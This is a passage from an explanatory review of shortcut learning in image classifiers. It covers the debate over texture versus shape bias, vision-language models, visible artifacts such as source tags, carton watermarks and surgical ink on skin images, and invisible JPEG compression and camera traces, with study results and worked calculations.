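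Hermann and colleagues found a more likely cause in *augmentation*, the standard practice of randomly altering training pictures to give a network more variety. A common form cuts out a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. The enlarged part may show a cat's fur but not its outline. When they always used the centre of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, although its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Random cropping can therefore increase reliance on texture, even though it reduces reliance on the background.

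Augmentations that disturb the surface had the opposite effect. The table shows what happened to ResNet-50 as the researchers added one change after another.

| Training, with changes added in turn | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
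| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Random noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent changes | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of answers based on shape more than tripled, so the higher ratio does not come only from worse recognition of textures. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points, which suggests that texture is useful evidence on ImageNet, where some labels are closely related dog breeds that can have similar outlines but different coats.

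Changing the architecture mattered less. Hermann and colleagues found that the texture bias stayed about the same when they replaced convolution with self-attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine distant parts of a picture. They could also recover more shape information from the later layers than the networks' answers reflected, so these networks too encoded a feature without fully using it.

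More recently, Park and colleagues tested how long the effects of training last, and found that networks that had learned to ignore a texture quickly came to rely on it when further training made it predictive. They again used their photographs with overlaid textures, but trained two convolutional networks from scratch. After training in which the textures matched the objects only at chance level, the networks gave the texture's class for 6.8% of conflict pictures. This rose to 82.7% after one further pass through training data in which the textures were highly predictive, and to 100% after 48 passes.

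### Objections to the conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to three features of the conflict experiment:

- **The texture is not pure.** Style transfer also carries over colour and pieces of shape. In a picture of a boat with the texture of chairs, recognisable parts of chairs may remain, so an answer of "chair" could come from local shape.
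- **The texture covers the whole picture.** The program paints the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all positions, so the texture's class gets more evidence than the shape's.
- **The answer buttons showed shapes.** People clicked on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match outlines.

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with textures and left the surroundings white. The networks showed less texture bias on these pictures, as one would expect if the painted backgrounds had inflated it. However, Geirhos and colleagues considered the results hard to interpret because shape and texture were less clearly separated than in the style-transfer pictures.

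The icons could have increased people's measured shape bias, but they cannot explain the networks' answers. They are also unlikely to explain all of the human bias, since people still showed a strong shape bias when told to report the texture. That evidence is weaker because those people probably used the same icons.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in samples of the conflict pictures. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people cannot agree on what a texture shows, they may answer by shape partly because they have no clear alternative.

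Networks also did poorly on the pictures. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all their ImageNet labels, the top answer matched the shape for 4% of pictures and the texture for 21%. The remaining three quarters matched neither. Shape bias excludes these answers, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

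A higher shape bias can make a damaged network look more human. Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the precision of ResNets' internal numbers from 32 bits to 2. Shape bias rose on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. On clearer pictures that showed each cue separately, the networks became worse at recognizing both shape and texture.

### Removing one cue at a time

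Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into a grid of tiles and shuffled the tiles. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, which they call global shape. A 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels, which they call local shape. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to grey.

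They used 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of a given photograph, so they could not recognise a shuffled cat from having seen the intact one. Each image again appeared for a fifth of a second. The answer buttons now showed category names instead of icons, and people could also choose "not clear".

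The table shows accuracy on altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but the modern version had stronger augmentation and longer training.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
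| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted by shuffling image tiles. People kept 76% on the shuffled images. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each tile intact, so a network that needed only texture should have done much better. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks mainly rely on local shape, and suggest that this reliance may have been mistaken for a texture bias in the conflict experiment.

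Training again made a large difference. The modern ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid as the standard one. Some of this advantage may come from practice with similar damage, because modern augmentation can include blanking out squares of a picture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that shuffling adds artificial seams that a network may respond to.

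The two edits also differed in severity. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about half of the texture at nearly the same setting, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The difference between 80% and 28% could therefore partly reflect how much each edit removed.

### Preferring a cue and needing it

Even with perfect edits, the two experiments would measure different things. A conflict test measures *preference*, which is the cue a model uses when two cues point to different answers, while a removal test measures *need*, which is how much the model's accuracy falls without a cue. Both are forms of reliance, although Burgert and colleagues use that word only for need.

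Suppose the two invented networks below each give a class points for its outline and points for its coat. When the outline and coat match different classes, the network picks the class with more points. On an ordinary picture, it recognises the animal only if the right class reaches a certain total.

| | Points for outline | Points for coat | Total required | Answer in a conflict | Recognises animal without texture | Recognises animal without shape |
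|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3 | 4 | 2 | Texture | Yes | Yes |
| Network B | 3 | 2 | 4 | Shape | No | No |

A network can always classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still recognise objects from their outlines alone. Another can classify by shape in such conflicts, yet fail to recognise an ordinary animal without its texture. A strong preference for texture is therefore compatible with a weak need for it, and the results of Geirhos and of Burgert contradict each other less directly than their titles do.

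A network's preference for texture and its need for texture predict different failures. A network that prefers texture may mislabel an object whose surface pattern is misleading, such as a horse wearing a zebra-striped blanket, while a network that needs texture may fail when the pattern is missing, as with a horse in fog. Geirhos and colleagues showed that several networks usually follow texture when it conflicts with shape and covers the whole picture, but not that those networks would fail without it. Burgert and colleagues showed that a standard ResNet-50 can often do without much of the texture in clear photographs of familiar objects, but they did not show how it would label the horse in the blanket.

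### Replies to the removal experiment

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, dispute the conclusion about what models need, because one edit may have destroyed more useful information than the other. The usual measures of shape do not settle this. For example, moving a whole picture five pixels sideways lowers them sharply but does not make the object harder to recognise.

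Jiang and colleagues therefore built a common scale for damage. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features, which do not come from any of the networks under test. They then calculated $J$, the spread between the averages of the 16 categories divided by the spread within the categories. A high $J$ means that the categories are easy to tell apart. The damage that an edit does is

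$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

so if an edit lowers $J$ from 2.0 to 1.5, the score is 0.25. They blurred pictures to weaken texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, and compared blurs with warps of similar SDI. All five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, kept less accuracy under blur, which suggests that they need texture more than shape.

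This result alone does not overturn the earlier one. Jiang and colleagues changed the edits and also matched their strength, so the matching may not be what reversed the conclusion. Blur also softens edges. At one typical setting, a measure of how well edge gradients survived fell to 57% of its original value, so some of the lost accuracy may come from lost shape information. The researchers limit their conclusion to the edits, networks, pictures and features they used.

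Kim and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by making pictures that contain one cue each. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Their score for each cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the right label among the network's answers, so a right label ranked first counts 1 and one ranked second counts one half. Texture's share of the two scores was 0.49 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the older conflict pictures.

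A share near one half suggests that this network can use both cues, but it doesn't show which cue the network would follow if they conflicted, because the two never appear together. The share also depends on the choice of classes, since a network might do better with shape only because hourglasses are easier to recognize than brain coral.

The experimental results are more consistent about the scale of the features networks use than about whether those features are "texture" or "local shape". Networks trained with older methods depend heavily on small-scale detail and less on the arrangement of large parts. The choice of label depends partly on how the images were edited, because a single edit can affect both texture and local shape. Blurring a cat's face, for example, weakens both its fur and the edges of its eyes.

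### Vision-language models

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of vision-language models on the original conflict pictures. When the models chose the best description of a picture from the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When they wrote a short caption instead, most had similar figures, but one fell to 38.2%. The models followed shape more often than the ResNet-50 (22%) but much less often than people (96%).

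Part of the difference comes from the component that processes the picture. In many of these models it is a version of CLIP, which has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. The attached language model also has an effect. A complete model's shape bias ranged from 9.5% lower to 7.4% higher than that of its picture component. In the models that Gavrikov and colleagues could examine more closely, one answer received nearly all the confidence. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second most likely answer did not match the other cue in 70.7% of cases, as if the model had discarded that cue.

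Users can influence which cue a model relies on by changing the question. Asking for the texture usually lowered shape bias, while asking for the shape often changed little. Gavrikov and colleagues also had a language model write and revise prompts. With the best of these, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72%, with little change in accuracy. The researchers tested the prompts on the same pictures used to tune them, so the range shows what is possible rather than what a user should expect. The commercial models they tested included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which have since had several successors, so these figures may not describe current products.

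Later tests that do not set shape against texture also find that models trained on captions rely more on shape. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, CLIP was the model closest to people. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart, after training a simple classifier on top of each. All three showed a clear shape preference on the new pictures, but only one did on the older pictures, where shape and texture conflict. DINOv2, which learns from pictures without text, gave similar results, so captions are not the only possible cause.

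### When texture is the intended feature

All these experiments treat shape as the right answer, which is reasonable for cats and bottles. In other tasks, the label describes the surface. To identify a weave, a textile mill needs a model that uses the repeating pattern of threads and ignores whether the cloth is a shirt or a curtain. ImageNet also has labels of this kind, such as "honeycomb" and "dishrag", which people can recognise from a small patch.

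Burgert and colleagues examined how much models rely on each cue in different fields. They applied their edits to five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images, and used a ResNet-50 for all of them. The datasets have different numbers of classes, so the researchers rescaled accuracy so that 0 is chance level and 1 is the accuracy on unedited images.

On everyday photographs, disrupting local shape lowered accuracy the most, while weakening texture or removing colour had little effect. On images of land, weakening texture lowered accuracy substantially in all five collections, and by more than in either of the other domains. Classes such as fields and residential areas have no typical outline, so a model has to recognise them by patterns such as crop rows or closely spaced roofs. Colour also mattered for these images, probably because it is closely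 linked to the type of land cover.

Results varied more across the medical collections, and large differences between tasks are lost in an average for "medical imaging". Weakening texture moderately reduced performance on PathMNIST (microscope images of tissue) and BloodMNIST (blood cells), but had little effect on images of the retina or of skin lesions. Removing colour reduced performance on most of the collections, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey.

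These results show which cues the networks needed, but not whether those cues were legitimate. In histology, the study of tissue under a microscope, the arrangement and grain of cells can be part of what a pathologist looks for, so training a histology model to ignore texture could remove evidence it should use. But colour in the same images may come partly from how a laboratory stained the tissue. Where texture is the intended feature, the shortcut may be coarser, low-frequency variation in brightness.

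Whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task. A model that labels a leopard-print sofa "leopard" is taking a shortcut if its task is to name objects, but its answer is correct if the task is to name the pattern on the fabric. For the pattern task, a model that answered "sofa" would be relying on the wrong cue.

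## Visible artifacts: tags, watermarks, rulers and ink

*Visible artifacts* include a photo agency's name in the corner of a picture, a camera's date stamp, and a doctor's ruler beside a mole. They come from how someone took, labelled or handled the picture, not from the object or its background.

Artifacts often lie outside the object's outline, as backgrounds do, but they differ in origin. A wooden hurdle at a riding competition is an accompanying object because it would stand in the field even if nobody took a picture, whereas the agency's name exists only in the picture. Hurdles appear with horses because riders jump them. The name appears with horses because of where one collection got its pictures, so that link may disappear once the pictures come from somewhere else.

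### The source tag on horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that used hurdles and a name in the corner of the picture to recognise horses. The paper compares two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that describes small patches of a picture, summarises these descriptions over several regions and applies a linear rule to the result. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The two had almost the same average precision for horses, 80.5% for the older classifier and 81.6% for the network. Average precision measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest.

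To see what each model was using, the researchers made *heatmaps*, pictures that mark the regions said to have contributed most to a model's answer. Their method starts with the model's output $f(x)$ and passes it backwards through the model, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution, until every pixel $p$ has a relevance $R_p$ and

$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but for some pictures the older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and they came from the same horse-themed website. The collection had been a standard benchmark for years, but no one had reported the tags.

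The researchers then edited some pictures to check whether the tag affected the answer. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labelled the car a horse. These are single examples, but across the test set the older classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones.

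Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the network ignored the tag because it had already learned about horses from ImageNet, which is larger and more varied. They did not train the same network without ImageNet to test this.

### Grouping the heatmaps

People had first noticed the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time, which is too slow for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups:

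1. It makes a heatmap for every picture of one class.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, here 20 × 20 squares.
3. It links each heatmap to the few that are most similar to it.
4. It looks for groups with many links inside them and few links between them.

The last step uses a matrix $W$, in which $W_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, $D$, has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. In the simplest version of the method, the program calculates the eigenvalues of

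$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if links connect 60 heatmaps into one group and another 40 into a second, with no links between the two groups, exactly two eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researchers look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

SpRAy found four groups in the older classifier's horse pictures. In one, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two they highlighted the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. SpRAy separated these two groups because it compares the positions of the relevant pixels, not what they show. Someone still has to look at each group and work out what its pictures have in common.

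The researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it again only tested SpRAy. SpRAy also led to a new discovery in the deep network. This network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty strips at the edges by repeating the outermost pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced smooth blue bands, and SpRAy found a group of heatmaps that highlighted them. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting the heatmaps by hand. Filling the strips with random noise instead lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", although Lapuschkin and colleagues do not think the network relied mainly on the strips.

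### The carton watermark

Large modern networks can also rely on printed marks. *Carton* (a cardboard box) is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and many of its training pictures have Chinese writing across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that the writing names carton factories or people to contact there. They suspect that cartons and Chinese writing appear together in ImageNet because such pictures on the web carry the maker's details. Heatmaps of a ResNet-50 on these pictures highlighted the writing.

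None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, the usual test set, has the watermark. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of pictures overall. This was a hint of the problem, but a class can score low for many reasons.

To test the watermark directly, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by printing the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times in half-transparent white across the centre of every validation picture. They tested 19 models on it. In the table, the third column of figures shows how much the watermark raised a model's average probability for "carton" across all pictures, and the last column shows how much it raised accuracy on pictures of cartons.

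| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Accuracy with watermark | Rise in probability of "carton" | Rise in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 49.4% | 7.56 points | 40 points |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted pictures | 60.1% | 42.8% | 4.91 points | 52 points |
| ViT-B/32, standard training | 75.9% | 67.2% | 1.20 points | 34 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | 72.1% | 0.01 points | 12 points |
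| SWAG ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 88.5% | 85.4% | 0.35 points | 18 points |
| Average of all 19 models | 78.6% | 67.9% | 1.74 points | 26.7 points |

The average drop of 10.7 points depends heavily on which models the researchers included. Seven of the 19 were versions of ResNet-50, and these had the seven largest drops. The other twelve lost about 6 points on average. All the models date from early 2023 or earlier, so the figures do not show how newer ones behave.

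The drop in accuracy also overstates how often the models switched to "carton". ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but its average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.56 points. The model must have chosen other labels in many of the new errors, and the writing may have made some objects harder to recognise.

Results with other kinds of writing support this. An Arabic version lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by 7.8 points but raised its accuracy on cartons by only 4 points, or two pictures out of 50. A Korean version lowered overall accuracy by 12.3 points and raised accuracy on cartons by 34. Writing that more closely resembled the characters in the training pictures generally pushed the network further towards "carton", though an exact match was not necessary. The rise in accuracy on cartons is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall drop, because covering part of a box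 should not make it easier to recognise.

CLIP showed the effect too, although it was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures that other developers had used to train versions of CLIP, so a larger web collection can contain the same spurious correlation.

The researchers also retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with random East Asian characters in random places. Its accuracy drop on ImageNet-W shrank from 25.4 points to 5.8, with almost no change in its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Training on repainted pictures, which reduces reliance on texture, did not help. The extra accuracy on watermarked cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three pictures.

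### Surgical ink

In skin pictures, an artifact may be on the patient's body. Doctors often draw on the skin with a violet dye to mark a lesion, such as a mole, that they plan to remove. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether this ink affects a network that recognises melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and was already approved as a medical device in Europe (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*). They chose the mark first and then tested for its effect, unlike the people who found the horse tag.

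They used three sets of pictures of the same 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas and 107 harmless moles. One set had no ink, one had ink beside the lesion, and one was cropped close to the lesion. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole.

| | No ink | Ink | Cropped |
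|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas that the network flagged, out of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Harmless moles that the network flagged, out of 107 | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Share of harmless moles correctly cleared | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, but the AUC fell only slightly. The network still ranked most melanomas above most harmless moles, so the ink seems mainly to have raised scores and pushed many harmless moles over the alarm threshold. A higher threshold would not solve this in a clinic where only some lesions have ink, because the network could then miss unmarked melanomas.

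A network could learn to associate ink with melanoma from an archive in which doctors had mostly marked the lesions that worried them. The ink would then be real evidence of melanoma, since doctors' suspicions are often right, but it would only reflect what the doctor already suspected. Software that relies on the ink can't give that doctor an independent second opinion, and it may lead to an unnecessary operation for a patient whose harmless mole was marked.

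Cropping gave the best results, even compared with pictures that never had ink. The skin around a lesion may have caused other errors, or the closer view may have helped. Cropping can also remove useful evidence. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study of a different network, notes that its close-up pictures showed too little surrounding skin to judge sun damage.

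That study shows how the risk depends on the task, although it did not repeat the ink experiment. Its researchers kept pictures with surgical markings because they thought the markings were probably less of a problem in their data, where every lesion needed removal and none was harmless. They acknowledged that doctors might still outline thick, suspicious-looking melanomas more often, which would link the ink to the distinction their network had to learn.

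### Rulers, patches and planted marks

Many skin-cancer models train on pictures from ISIC, a large public collection. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2019 edition contains surgical markings, plasters, rulers and camera reflections that are known to act as shortcuts. Doctors may be more likely to measure lesions that look worrying, so a network could learn to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer.

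Some ISIC pictures of harmless moles also contain large coloured patches stuck to the skin. These could cause the opposite error, because a network that had learned to associate patches with harmless moles might classify a melanoma beside a patch as harmless. A missed melanoma is usually worse than a false alarm. But the presence of rulers and patches in the collection does not show how much a particular network relies on them.

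To control how strongly an artifact was linked to melanoma, Rane and colleagues added an artificial microscope-lens mark to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures and trained ten networks. The networks relied on the mark more as it became more common. To measure this reliance, the researchers estimated how much of the variation in a layer's activity each of 18 features explained after accounting for the others. In the output, the share explained by the mark rose from about zero to 43%.

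The network that had never trained with the lens still encoded it in its early layers, but the signal disappeared in later ones. As the researchers made the lens more common among the melanomas in the test pictures, an ordinary probe assigned it up to 12% of the total importance, even though this network could not have learned to use it. The new measure assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers. Anyone checking a network for a known artifact therefore needs to make sure they are not just measuring a correlation in their own test pictures.

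### Why marks are easy to learn

A source tag looks almost the same in every image, while horses vary in color, distance and viewing angle. A network needs many examples to learn what horses have in common, but a few small filters may be enough to detect a particular line of text. High contrast makes the tag's signal even stronger. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the tag is highly available, so a network may use it even when another feature is somewhat more reliable.

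A fixed position helps some models more than others. The Fisher vector classifier summarises different regions of the picture separately, so a tag that is always in the lower left corner affects the same few numbers in the summary. To use the tag, the linear rule only has to give those numbers a large weight. A convolutional network gains less from a fixed position, but it can still learn a mark that always looks the same.

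In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) marked chest X-rays with symbols, each standing for one of five findings, such as fluid around the lungs. During training, 81% of the X-rays had the symbols for the findings that were present, 9% had the symbols for those that were absent, and the rest had none. They then tested a ResNet-50 on X-rays from another collection.

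| Training | AUC without symbols | AUC with symbols on the right pictures | AUC with symbols on the wrong pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symbols | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| With symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| With symbols, then further training without them | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so 0.001 means that the network ranked almost every picture the wrong way round. Without symbols, it did as well as the network that had never seen them, so testing it only on unmarked X-rays would not have revealed the problem. It had learned to recognise the findings, but the symbols overrode them in its predictions, much as backgrounds overrode the birds in Kirichenko and colleagues' networks.

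Further training on unmarked pictures barely reduced the network's reliance on the symbols, probably because a rule about symbols causes no errors on pictures without them. To unlearn the rule, the network would need training pictures in which the symbols indicate the wrong answer.

Palepu and Beam also trained a model like CLIP on the marked X-rays and their written reports. After the same further training, it had an AUC of 0.648 when the symbols were on the wrong pictures, much better than 0.012. The reports did not mention the symbols, so the model may have learned to rely on them less. The symbols still affected it considerably, and Palepu and Beam acknowledge that the link they planted was probably stronger than a typical real one.

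### Why a rare mark can matter

Four fifths of the horse pictures had no source tag, so the tag may seem less important than a background that appears in nearly every picture of a class. But how often a class has a mark is different from how much the mark reveals when it appears. Suppose that a collection has 10,000 pictures, of which 500 show horses, and that a tag appears on 100 of the horse pictures and on 10 others. A picture with the tag then has a 91% chance of showing a horse, compared with 5% for a picture chosen at random. Using Dharmasiri and colleagues' measure of how strongly a cue goes with a class,

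$$B(\text{horse}, \text{tag}) = \frac{100/500}{110/10{,}000} \approx 18$$

Grass had a value of only 1.9 for the cows in the invented example, although it was behind 95% of them. Part of the difference comes from the number of classes, since half the animals were cows and the value could not exceed 2. In a collection with many classes, a mark that appears almost only in one class can be a very strong clue.

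An ordinary test would hardly reveal a shortcut based on this tag. Only 1.1% of the pictures have it, so a model's answers to those pictures can change its overall accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. The damage depends on how common the tag is where people use the model. If a website puts the same tag on every picture, the classifier may label all of that site's pictures as horses.

ImageNet-W creates a similar situation by putting the watermark on every test picture. Carton is only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but errors appeared across the other 999 as well. In a skin clinic, the change could come from a new rule that nurses must mark every lesion before photographing it.

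## Traces that people cannot see

An *invisible trace* is a regularity that people do not normally see, left in an image by a camera, scanner or file format. Anyone can see the ink a nurse puts on a lesion, but most of the marks left by the camera and the program that saves the picture are slight regularities in the pixel values. A network receives these values as numbers, so a difference too small for the eye to see can still change its answer.

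### How files and cameras leave traces

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, makes files smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. A program that saves a JPEG takes four steps:

1. It separates brightness from colour. At many settings it then stores the colour at half the width and height, a step called chroma subsampling.
2. It cuts the picture into squares of 8 × 8 pixels.
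3. It describes each square as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a plain square to fine checks.
4. It divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

Suppose the step for one pattern is 10 and its weights in three squares are 37, −12 and 4. The file stores 4, −1 and 0, and the viewing software multiplies these by 10 to get 40, −10 and 0. Every weight for this pattern is now a multiple of 10, and those closest to 0 have become 0. People can see the edges of the squares at low quality, but at high quality the picture usually looks unchanged.

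Resizing leaves other regularities. A program that enlarges a picture has to fill in new pixels, which is called *interpolation*. One simple method averages the neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 10, 20 and 40 becomes 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40, so every second pixel is exactly halfway between the two beside it. More complex methods leave more complex patterns.

Cameras add traces to an image before saving the file. A lens bends some colours slightly more than others and lets less light reach the corners. The points on a sensor do not all respond equally to the same light. Most sensors also measure only one colour at each point, so the camera's software estimates the other two from neighbouring points. Settings leave traces too. For example, raising the ISO speed in poor light amplifies the sensor's noise along with its signal. Many cameras write their settings into the file as text, but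 the networks in the experiments below received only the pixels.

### What image encoders retain

An *encoder* is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) showed that the numbers from 47 encoders keep traces of file and camera settings. With the best vision-language models, a simple classifier could tell which of six JPEG compression levels had been used on a picture, and was right more than 80% of the time. To test whether it could also identify the camera's maker, the researchers covered 95% of each picture so that it could not guess from the subject. With every vision-language model, it still picked the right maker out of nine more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

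The traces also affected how similarly an encoder represented two pictures. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Starting from one photograph, they used each encoder to search for the other photograph of the same thing. All the encoders did worse when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the starting photograph, and one fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

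### File settings and labels in ImageNet

*Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up by largely the same team, proposes that this sensitivity comes from shortcut learning. People tend to photograph and save pictures of one subject in similar ways, so a compression setting can become a clue to the label. To measure how strongly the two go together in ImageNet, the researchers used Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

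Here $n$ is the number of pictures and $k$ is the number of classes or of settings, whichever is smaller. The sum runs over every combination of class and setting. $O$ is the number of pictures with that combination, and $E$ is the number expected if class and setting were unrelated. V ranges from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible link).

For example, suppose 300 of 500 cow pictures and 200 of 500 camel pictures have a high quality setting, and the rest have a low one. If animal and quality setting were unrelated, each of the four combinations would contain 250 pictures. The actual counts each differ from this by 50, so $\chi^2 = 4 \times 50^2/250 = 40$ and $V = \sqrt{40/1000} = 0.2$. By comparison, the link between animal and ground in the invented training set has a V of 0.9.

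ImageNet's values are far lower, at 0.047 for the standard collection of 1,000 classes and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k. Some of this association may be chance. With 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, V would be about 0.03 even if settings and labels were unrelated, and slightly higher for the larger collection. The researchers rely only on the comparison between the two collections.

In four architectures, networks trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more information about file and camera settings than networks trained on the standard collection, and the settings interfered more with their answers. But ImageNet-21k also has many more pictures and labels, so the comparison cannot show that the stronger link was the cause.

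### Twenty-two compression settings

To isolate the link, the researchers controlled its strength. They combined 11 quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two ways of storing colour, which gave 22 settings. They assigned each ImageNet class one setting at random, then recompressed every picture, using its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. V was roughly equal to this probability. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each version of the dataset.

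About 45 classes shared each compression setting, so even a perfect link between class and setting could only narrow 1,000 labels down to about 45. The link still had a large effect. As it strengthened, the networks' accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link. On ordinary test pictures, accuracy hardly changed with a weak link but fell noticeably with a strong one. Using the ground to tell cows from camels shows the same pattern, but here the cue was a difference in rounding and colour storage. When the link was perfect, pictures from two of the classes grouped by compression setting in the network's internal activity, and the classes were almost completely mixed.

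The network trained without any link between class and compression setting could barely identify compression settings, and was worse at it than a network trained on unaltered ImageNet. The researchers take this as evidence that the weak natural link in ImageNet already has an effect. But random recompression also exposes the network to every class at every setting, which may train it to ignore compression, so the difference could come from that exposure as well as from the missing link.

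The researchers also tested which layers retained the information. In both a network trained on unaltered ImageNet and one trained with a strong link, a probe could accurately identify the compression setting after the first two of five blocks of layers, and did better still after the third. In later blocks, the probe's accuracy fell for the first network but kept rising for the second. Early layers apparently pick up low-level traces easily, and training determines whether later layers discard them.

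### Camera settings in web pictures

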